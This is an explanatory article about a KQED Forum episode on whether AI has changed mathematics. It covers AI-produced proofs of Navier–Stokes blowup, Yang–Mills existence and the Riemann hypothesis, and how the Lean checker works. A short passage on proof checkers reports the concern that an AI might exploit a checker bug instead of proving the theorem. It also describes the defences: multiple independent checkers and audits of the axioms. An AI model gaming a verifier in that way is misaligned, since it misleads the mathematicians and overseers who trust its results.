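# KQED's December 2026 discussion of whether AI has changed mathematics forever

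## The program, its guests and the question it asked

*Forum* is a live call-in talk show on KQED, the public radio station in San Francisco. It airs on weekdays from 9 to 11 a.m., and Alexis Madrigal hosts the first hour. On Tuesday, December 1, 2026, that hour was about artificial intelligence (AI) and mathematics. The guests were Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, and two graduate students, Hanna Mularczyk of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Henry Bosch of Stanford University. KQED published the episode's web page, *Has AI Changed the Field of Mathematics Forever?*, on November 30 and updated it on the day of the broadcast. The details below come from that page and from Madrigal's opening words in its computer-generated transcript, which KQED warns may contain errors.

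KQED introduced the episode with three famous problems that AI has "purported to solve". The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The Navier–Stokes problem is about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, and the Yang–Mills existence problem is about whether a theory that physicists use for the forces inside atoms makes mathematical sense. All three are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

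Madrigal dropped the cautious word "purported" on air, telling listeners that the field was in turmoil and that over the past year the top AI models had solved long-standing problems that people could not. This wording was better for the Riemann hypothesis, the most recent of the three. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof on November 20. Within days, volunteers had independently run the whole proof through a proof-checking program, and it passed, as DeepTech reported in *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

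KQED then asked where these results leave human mathematicians, what role they will play in discovery, and whether there is "even a place for them." It also promised a more personal conversation about what the guests get out of mathematics, how AI has affected their feelings for it, and what careers they can expect. In October, KQED's *Is Math a Canary in the AI Coal Mine?*, an interview with the mathematician Bryna Kra, had treated the upheaval in mathematics as a possible warning for other fields. The December discussion focused on mathematicians themselves. So did *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, which Christina Pagel (2026) published the day before the broadcast with the subtitle "An existential crisis of a post."

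### The guests

Strogatz is Cornell's Winokur professor for the public understanding of science and mathematics. He has written about mathematics for *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker*, as Hamilton (2025) notes in *Steven Strogatz Sees Hidden Unity in a World Full of Math*. In a 2022 episode of *The Joy of Why*, the Quanta Magazine podcast he now co-hosts with Janna Levin, he interviewed Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London about the effort to "teach" mathematics to a computer. On July 26, 2026, he and Levin led a live discussion of AI's proofs at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, and Quanta released the discussion as a special episode.

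Strogatz had also featured in Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine*, an October episode that follows him as he takes in how AI went from struggling with basic arithmetic to working on hard research problems in less than four years. He had a new book to discuss, too. *Big Math*, written with Alex Townsend, is about using machines to do mathematics on problems with millions of unknowns. Science Friday ran an excerpt in November, *'Big Math' is here, and humans can shape its potential*.

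Mularczyk brought data from a survey of early-career mathematicians that she and two other MIT graduate students had released in October. It covered graduate students and postdoctoral researchers without a permanent post. The three had planned only a questionnaire for their own department, to go with a letter about the trouble AI was causing them, but it spread, and 268 people at nearly 60 institutions answered. According to DeepTech, the students carried on because prize-winners, technology executives and senior professors had led most of the public discussion, while the people with the least secure jobs had hardly spoken. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of respondents thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had been a few months before.

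Mularczyk also belongs to the group she surveyed. On her web page she describes herself as a fifth-year doctoral student "currently on the job market". Her field is combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite things, such as finding how many ways tiles can cover a region. She has mentored at Girls' Angle since 2022 and draws a mathematical comic for its bulletin.

The reason for inviting Bosch is less obvious, since KQED credits him with no book or survey. He is writing a dissertation under Otis Chodosh, according to Stanford University's profile *Otis Chodosh*. Chodosh works in differential geometry, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. Stanford announced in *Stanford mathematician Otis Chodosh wins New Horizons Prize* (2026) that he had won a $100,000 prize for early-career researchers. Bosch therefore brought a second student's view, from another department,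 probably another branch of mathematics, and a campus in KQED's region.

One guest holds a named chair at a major university, and the other two have yet to find a permanent post. KQED invited nobody from an AI company and none of the people who announced the three proofs. The guest list suits a program about what it is like to be a mathematician this year better than one about what the AI systems did.

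### Conjectures, proofs and formal proofs

Research mathematicians work on questions that nobody has answered, and finding an argument is only part of the work. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on doctoral programs, says a mathematician must be able to formulate precise questions, use definitions well, build and assess proofs, choose telling examples and counterexamples, recognize structure, and take part in a research community. People also do mathematics for different reasons. In *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow mentions the pleasure of seeing new ideas, framing good questions, teaching, and proving a theorem after a long struggle and then impressing one's peers. An AI that proves theorems threatens the last pleasure much more directly than the others.

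A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people believe to be true but have not yet proved. Belief can rest on a great deal of evidence and still be wrong. In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed a general rule about sums of powers. One consequence was that nobody could write the fifth power of a whole number as a sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. No exception turned up for almost two centuries. Then in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found one by computer search:

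27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

This is why mathematicians insist on proof, an argument that covers every case at once. For example, a proof can show that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, or 2(a + b + 1), which is even because it is twice a whole number. This settles infinitely many cases, which checking examples could not do.

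Proofs at the research frontier can run to hundreds of pages. Mathematicians write them in ordinary prose mixed with symbols and skip steps that an expert can fill in. Other experts read them before a journal accepts them. This process depends on trust and patience, and mistakes get through.

In a formal proof, a person or an AI system writes the statement and the whole argument in a computer language, and a program checks every step. The most widely used such language is Lean. Its checker accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics, or from something it has already accepted. Even regrouping 2a + 2b + 2 into 2(a + b + 1) needs a justification. So that people don't have to start from the axioms each time, researchers and amateurs around the world have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

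Formal proof is especially valuable when a machine writes the argument, because the checker works the same way whatever the source, and nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. The Riemann proof came in this form and is about 17 million lines long. After the check, a reader may still not understand why the result holds well enough to explain it and use its ideas elsewhere.

For KQED's question, a result counts as AI-produced if an AI system found its main argument, even if people later checked, simplified or explained it. A human proof that someone translated into Lean with a chatbot's help does not count.

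### From the PhD to a permanent post

Two of the three guests are near the start of a mathematician's long training, and the anxiety around the program is hard to understand without knowing what that training involves. In the United States, a doctorate in mathematics usually takes five or six years. Students begin with courses and problem sets, then take written and oral qualifying exams. Next, they read with an adviser to find a research topic. They finish by writing a dissertation of original results and defending it before a committee.

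The next step is a postdoctoral position, or postdoc, a temporary research job that lasts two or three years and often includes some teaching. Many people hold more than one, in different cities. The goal is a tenure-track job, a university post that can become permanent after a review, typically in about the sixth year. Someone who starts a PhD at 22 may be close to 40 before knowing whether they will have a permanent job.

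At each stage, a committee that knows the candidates slightly or not at all compares them, and it relies heavily on their published papers. Mathematicians have usually shown that they can do the work by being the first to prove something new. A student may spend two years on a single problem. If an AI system solves it in the second year, the student may lose the main evidence in a job application.

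The broadcast also fell in the middle of the hiring season, since American departments take most applications in the autumn. *Proofs and Prompts*, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI, ran a special series from October 19 to 23 for people considering a PhD, doing one, or looking for a postdoc. In one entry, *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), University of Connecticut professor Álvaro Lozano-Robledo replied to an anonymous doctoral student. He urged colleagues, especially those with tenured and tenure-track jobs, to read the student's post because so many students think the same way.

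### What "changed forever" could mean

KQED's title combines questions about how large the change is, whether it is permanent, and what it affects. It helps to separate them because a large change can be temporary, and a change could transform the profession of mathematics without harming the subject, or the reverse.

Two statements from early 2026 are useful for judging the size of the change. In February Fortnow compared AI to a graduate student early in training, good at searching the literature, drafting papers and exploring known concepts. He wrote that only a few months earlier he would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem. *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), a blog post from March 5, contains a more demanding test. Its author had not yet seen an AI settle a big question "that most mathematicians have heard of" and that many people had worked on. The Riemann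 hypothesis fits that description as well as any problem could, and it was proved less than nine months later.

Mathematicians' mood also changed, though less evenly. In the summer a reporter spoke with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and was surprised to find many of them optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. By October 5, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) was describing grief and anger. Both articles rely on reporters' samples, so neither measures the mood of the whole profession.

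Another way to judge size is by ideas. Early in the year Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had called the subject "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible case of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. Fortnow quoted the remark, did not disagree, and warned that the state of the art can change quickly. Hairer's standard is harder to apply than the one from March. A checker can certify a theorem in days, but somebody has to read a proof closely to find out whether it contains a new concept. Three days after the Riemann announcement, people did not yet understand those 17 million lines.

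Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, both of MIT's mathematics department, say in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. But they caution that a list of successes leaves out how many attempts failed and how much computing power or human guidance the successful ones needed. They also expect the effect on working mathematicians to lag behind the technology because of cost, restricted access and slow institutions. Even so, the change is large by the standard of March.

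Etingof and Gerovitch think the change cannot be reversed. Even if AI stopped improving today, they argue, mathematics "could no longer be practiced the old way." This claim does not depend on any forecast. If a machine can already write a respectable paper in an hour, a hiring committee can no longer treat such a paper as proof of its author's ability, and halting AI development would not change that. The two see "no button to opt out" for the community, though they respect individual mathematicians who choose to work without AI. Sinisa Slijepcevic, a professor at the University of Zagreb who also runs a company, reaches the same conclusion but is more cheerful about it. Slijepcevic (2026), in *Letter to young mathematicians*, calls the upheaval creative destruction and a major opportunity, and sees an instinct "to turn the clock back" in other mathematicians' open letters.

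Like the tools, a loss of mathematicians could prove permanent. Mathematics passes from person to person through long years of training, so if enough students leave, there will be fewer people to teach the next ones. One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that without adaptation "there's just no more math in 50 years." Universities and funders can still do something about this kind of loss, so "forever" does not describe it well as of December 2026. Mularczyk's survey bears most directly on this kind of loss.

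KQED's title refers to mathematics, but the questions under it are all about the people in the field. When a worried young reader wrote to Fortnow in February, he also discussed the two separately. He thought the subject would be fine because it has infinitely many concepts and there will always be more to explore. He called the outlook for mathematicians "more complicated". AI might never come up with new ideas, or it might become so strong that a conjecture it could not settle would not be worth a person's time. Fortnow guessed that the truth lay in between, and he advised going into research and being ready to change course.

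That division assumes that mathematics could flourish without mathematicians, which Tarik Aougab, a professor at Haverford College, denies. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) starts with the opposing view that what matters is the pursuit of truth, regardless of who or what pursues it. On that view, he argues, a society with a fixed sum to spend on mathematics should divide it among all candidates according to their capacity to produce mathematical truth, whether "a computational model, a human, a plank of wood, whatever". Aougab considers this a reasonable reading of the view but rejects it, because he defines mathematics as a human practice. A defender of the view could reply that people must still choose the questions and use the answers, so they would receive some of the money anyway. The amount would then depend on how useful they were to the machines' output, whereas under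 Aougab's definition their claim to support does not depend on that usefulness.

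## What AI has proved, and what counts as solving a problem

The proofs behind KQED's three examples are correct, but not all of them solve the full problem. OpenAI proved theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 and about Yang–Mills theory in October. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes theorem. Sixteen months earlier, the best-known evidence of AI's mathematical ability came from a competition for high-school students.

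### From competition problems to open ones

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Olympiad problems are hard, but the people who set them already know the answers, and a strong contestant can solve one in an hour or two.

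The First Proof challenge of February 2026 was closer to research. Its organizers posed ten questions from their own work whose answers they had not yet published. OpenAI posted its model's attempts on February 14 and thought at least five had a high chance of being correct, but it could not yet reliably tell which arguments worked. At first it also thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, then changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis.

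In May an OpenAI chatbot settled the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the chatbot produced the proof in response to a straightforward query. It was the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if people had found it without AI.

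The pace picked up in July, when Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes. The conjecture was about when a polynomial formula has a polynomial inverse, which always recovers the inputs from the outputs. As with the sum of fifth powers that disproved Euler's rule, finding the example was the hard part, and people could then check it by calculation.

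OpenAI released ten more results at the start of August (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz reproduced the list in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Some answer a yes-or-no question. For example, the model constructed a "non-sofic" group, a kind of algebraic object that nobody had known to exist. Others are improvements that leave the underlying question open, such as a tighter upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space.

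One of the ten concerns two players who cannot talk to each other and who sometimes lose a certain game even with their best strategy. The problem is to determine how quickly their chance of winning every copy shrinks when they play n copies at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen recalls proving in 2016 that when the players share quantum entanglement, the chance falls at least as fast as some power of n. OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially, which is much faster. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month before, and it made little progress. The new proof starts where the 2016 paper left off and overcomes the limits of its strategy. Yuen presumed the proof was correct but needed time to digest it.

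### Navier–Stokes: blowup with and without a force

If u is a fluid's velocity at each place and time, and p is the pressure, the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

The top line is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration. The right side is the sum of the push from pressure differences, the friction inside the fluid (its viscosity, with strength ν), and any outside force f, such as stirring. The bottom line means the fluid doesn't pile up or thin out anywhere.

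The prize problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A much simpler example of blow-up is a quantity y that grows at a rate equal to its own square, so dy/dt = y². If y starts at 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and has no finite value at time 1. The term (u · ∇)u also multiplies the velocity by itself, in a sense, so fast motion can produce faster motion. Viscosity counteracts this by smoothing out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalized sense, but he could not show that they stay smooth.

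The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In the first two, a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in a pattern that repeats in every direction (B). In the other two, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown, in unlimited space (C) or in a repeating pattern (D).

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already proved that a modified version of the equations can blow up. *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014) replaces the term that multiplies velocity by itself with an averaged one that, like the original, moves energy around without creating any. Conservation of energy alone is therefore not enough to prove that real Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth. The prize problem remained open because it concerns the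 original equations.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) announced a proof of statements C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, and its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite.

Allowing a force does not make the problem trivial. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equations, and call what is left over the force, but that force normally blows up too. OpenAI's system had to find a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous but cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that the published material narrowed the claim OpenAI had first made on a press call. The proof still meets the official terms on the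 force.

OpenAI's staff chose the problems, wrote the prompts and decided where to use the computing power. On September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents (copies of the model that can act on their own and use tools) received statements A and B, and others received C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, which gave them access to a great deal of human mathematics.

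The staff also set some easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and used its coding tool Codex to share useful ideas between the groups. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours putting it into Lean and checking it.

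AI produced this result, though people steered the search. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on what the agents had found. The agents could also build on recent human work, and credit for the approach is in dispute. Just before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* about proofs by Alpöge and Buckmaster of blowup with a smooth force in three related systems, including the Euler equations. Those proofs built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

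On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the force from Navier–Stokes itself. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this result is stronger than OpenAI's. Because zero counts as a smooth force, their flow also proves OpenAI's result, but OpenAI's flow would not settle the unforced case. Tao (2026) outlined the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

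Tao described this as one of the expected routes to such a result, and said the two had used AI heavily. The November proof is harder to call AI-produced than the September one, because people already had the broad plan and heavy use of AI could mean anything from finding the main argument to carrying out its details. The proof also has a Lean version.

Neither theorem makes the equations less useful. Scientific American overstated the problem when it called them "fatally flawed" in its report on OpenAI's proof. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, so a blowup marks a point where the equations stop describing the fluid. Engineers and forecasters already have a good practical idea of where their models work. Tao (2026) wrote on September 3, before either proof was public, that a blowup would be intellectually interesting but would not radically change how people model the weather or the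 climate.

### Yang–Mills: existence without the mass gap

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their type of theory in 1954, as the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, recounts. It resembles the theory of electricity and magnetism, except that the fields act on themselves. The difference lies in the last term of this formula:

F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + [A_μ, A_ν]

Here A is the basic field, F is its strength, and the labels μ and ν stand for time and the three directions of space. The bracket means A_μA_ν − A_νA_μ. In electromagnetism the values of A are ordinary numbers, which give the same product in either order, so the bracket is zero. In Yang–Mills theory they are matrices, or grids of numbers, for which the order of multiplication matters. The bracket term makes the field interact with itself, so gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, act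 directly on one another.

To turn this into a quantum theory, physicists in effect average over every possible configuration of the field, giving each a weight that depends on F. The predictions agree with experiments. But there are infinitely many configurations, and nobody had shown that the average has a precise mathematical meaning in four dimensions, three of space and one of time.

The prize problem, as officially described in Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, has two parts. The first is to prove that the quantum theory exists, meaning that it satisfies a list of strict mathematical requirements. The second is to prove that it has a "mass gap", a number Δ greater than zero such that every state of the theory other than empty space has an energy of at least Δ. A mass gap would mean that every particle the theory allows to exist by itself has mass, even though gluons have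 no mass of their own.

OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists on October 26. It had taken the result to a group of physicists, and five of them formed a committee to check it. The Nobel Prize winner David Gross chaired the committee, and its members included Arthur Jaffe, who had helped write the official problem. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), which contains the committee's statements, describes the proof as "LLM produced", meaning produced by a large language model. On November 3 the committee was comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

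The proof became public in stages. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported on November 5 that the Lean version would come first and that 1,147 written pages would follow later. The Lean files went online on November 10 with a part still missing, according to Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

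In their fourth statement, on November 25, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but the physicists had the difficult task of deciding "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A different theory could also have satisfied the theorem, so proving it was not enough, even if OpenAI had in fact constructed the right theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

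That verdict covers "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but not the quarks they bind together inside protons and neutrons. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, describes a broader review that also includes the full theory of the strong force, with quarks, and "completions of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of known particles. The committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on November 25 and marked it as unassessed.

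The mass gap was still open when *Forum* went on air. Antipov (2026) wrote in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, a Russian explainer published the same day, that a physics puzzle in this area was still worth a million dollars. KQED's wording was accurate on this point because it named only the "Yang-Mills Existence Problem". The prize requires a solution to both existence and the mass gap.

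### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof of more than the original problem

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For s = 2 the sum comes to about 1.645. Euler found that the same function is also a product with one factor for each prime number:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2^s) × 1/(1 − 1/3^s) × 1/(1 − 1/5^s) × …

Studying the zeta function is therefore a way to learn about the primes. Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and can be plotted as a point on a plane. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one natural way to extend the function to the rest of the plane, except at s = 1, where it becomes infinite.

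A zero is a value of s for which ζ(s) = 0. Some are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line. The one nearest the real axis is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the estimate is too high by about 3,100. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error there must be less than about 92,000, and a similar limit, a little larger than the square root of the number, applies however far one counts. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, calls this limit the best possible control over how far the count can stray. A zero off the line would allow much larger errors.

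Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding one off the line. Claude had also tried to prove the hypothesis before November and failed. According to Anthropic, the attempt unintentionally led to a new result, which Claude wrote up as a paper. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two of the company's own mathematicians, then examined the work.

Alpöge posted the complete proof on November 20 as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Williams estimates that this is more Lean code than people had ever written. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge said the proof he made with Claude took up more than 250,000 pages.

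The code proves five theorems, one of which goes further than Riemann did. Dirichlet L-functions are relatives of the zeta function that have the same kind of sum, but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. One example, 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, helps compare the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave 3. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the corresponding zeros of these functions also lie on the line. If every coefficient is 1, the sum is the zeta function, so Riemann's original problem is a special case.

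Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, specifies that "generalized Riemann hypothesis" here covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Some mathematicians use the name for larger families of functions, so the proof settles the whole Millennium problem and a good deal more, but not every statement called the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude to help run the checks and posted the results as they came in. By the evening of November 20, all 175,187 files had compiled without errors and independently written checking programs had accepted the proof, though a few other runs were still going. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. The volunteers had also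 used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. This avoided the trouble that the Yang–Mills committee had with OpenAI's theorem.

It is less clear how much of the mathematics was Alpöge's. He wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", while Tao described him as having generated it with an internal AI model. Within days, Mowshowitz (2026) devoted a whole section of *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* to how much Alpöge had mattered. The Lean code cannot settle the question because it contains the steps of the argument but no record of who thought of them.

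Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, on why this proof differed from the earlier ones. People had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign for decades, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. With the earlier proofs, a skeptic could reasonably wonder whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking for one problem, but it doesn't show that AI can solve any problem someone names. OpenAI's September effort began with every open Millennium problem and ended with one solution, though the company had moved agents off the others before the agents had much chance to solve them.

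### What counts as solved

The Clay Institute's wording is the obvious standard for its own problems, and by that standard OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September. But the question of whether a fluid can blow up without an external force wasn't settled until November. A proof can satisfy an official statement and still leave out something people wanted to know, because the statement reflects somebody's choice about how to pose the question. Conversely, mathematicians learned something about Navier–Stokes from Tao's 2014 theorem, which didn't meet the official terms.

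Partial results cause more confusion, because headlines rarely have room to explain them. A proof of existence is a substantial theorem in its own right, but "AI solves Yang–Mills" would lead anyone who knows the problem's full name, "Yang–Mills existence and mass gap", to think the mass gap had been proved too. The title of Mowshowitz's August post is misleading in the same way, because the results for several of the ten "solved" problems are improved bounds.

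A correct proof of the whole problem may still leave people unable to say why the result is true. Tao ranked the three results of November 20 from most to least "digested". The Euler proof, which Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with Matei Coiculescu, came first because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes paper came second because it is "technically human-readable" but needs proper rewriting. The Riemann proof came last. Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and other fields, and he expected it to take some time to digest.

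Geometers had met this problem in August, when Alpöge announced that the six-sphere, the six-dimensional counterpart of a ball's surface, has a complex structure, meaning that it can be described consistently using complex numbers as coordinates. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that it was in some sense the simplest shape for which nobody knew whether such a structure existed. He also said the nearly 100-page paper, which Alpöge had written with Claude, was "so poorly written" that even experts found it hard to read. The result has a formal proof, but in early September mathematicians had only begun to digest it.

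It seems best to call a problem solved once its official statement has a correct proof, and to treat explanation as a separate achievement. Otherwise nobody could say when a problem is solved, since people understand proofs to different degrees and keep finding better explanations. By this definition, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes are solved, and Yang–Mills is half solved.

People also use "solved" more loosely. After OpenAI's September announcement, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether mathematics as a whole was about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. Strictly speaking, nobody has solved either game. Machines beat every human player, but no one has proved what would happen if both sides played perfectly from the opening position. Mathematics does not even have a fixed set of questions to finish, so the comparison works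 only as a claim about machines outperforming people.

KQED's phrase "purported to solve" would have been right for the Riemann proof on the morning of November 20. By November 30, when KQED published its page, it was out of date for all three results, because checkers had accepted the formal proofs and people had confirmed that the theorems matched the problems KQED named. Clay has not awarded a prize for any of them, but this doesn't show that the proofs are in doubt, because its rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years, and OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. "Purported" would better suit another attempt at the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz mentions, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who says it is far from ready.

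## A checked proof and an understood proof

On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof. Three days later The Register quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) repeats the remark. Both statements were right, because people can be certain of a theorem from a computer check without knowing why it is true.

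### How Lean checks a proof

Everything in Lean has a type, a label for what kind of thing it is. The number 3 has the type "natural number". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, a program works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Bertrand Russell introduced type theory in 1903, after finding a paradox in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The grammar of type theory doesn't allow that set to be written down.

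A one-line theorem has all the parts:

`theorem down_up (n : Nat) (h : 1 ≤ n) : n - 1 + 1 = n := Nat.sub_add_cancel h`

A proof in Lean relies on earlier definitions. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so subtraction is defined to stop at 0. For example, 5 − 3 is 2, but 3 − 5 is 0.

The statement runs from the theorem's name to the sign `:=`. In words, if n is a natural number and h is a proof that n is at least 1, then n − 1 + 1 = n. The proof term after the sign uses `Nat.sub_add_cancel`, a theorem from Lean's library that turns any proof that m ≤ n into a proof that n − m + m = n. Applied to h, it gives a proof that n − 1 + 1 = n. This matches the statement, so Lean accepts the theorem.

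Without the condition 1 ≤ n, the theorem would be false. If n is 0, then n − 1 is also 0, and adding 1 gives 1. No proof term would have the right type, so Lean would reject every attempted proof.

For longer proofs, people and AI systems usually write commands called tactics, such as one that splits the argument into cases, and Lean builds the proof term from them. The software that does this is large and may have bugs, but they do little harm because the kernel, a small program that applies only the basic rules of the logic, still has to check the finished term.

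The kernel could have bugs as well. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and several turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, as Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem it was given. Breitner has not seen one try this unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers by different authors, which probably won't share a bug. Breitner had also just written a checker called con-leche, which is formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false theorem. Volunteers used it to check the Riemann proof.

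They also looked at the proof's axioms, which matters because an author can declare any assumption to be an axiom, and the kernel will then allow it. Sutherland found that the five theorems in Alpöge's code depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The kernel's acceptance therefore establishes that the statements, exactly as written, follow from those axioms.

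### What a checker leaves to people

A checker cannot determine whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone adds the condition "n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n" to a theorem about primes. Many readers would think the condition is obviously true. In Lean it is false, because 0 − 1 is defined as 0 for natural numbers, and a false condition implies anything. A checker would therefore correctly accept a very short proof of "if n − 1 + 1 = n for every n, then the Riemann hypothesis is true". A reader who gave the minus sign its everyday meaning would wrongly conclude that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved.

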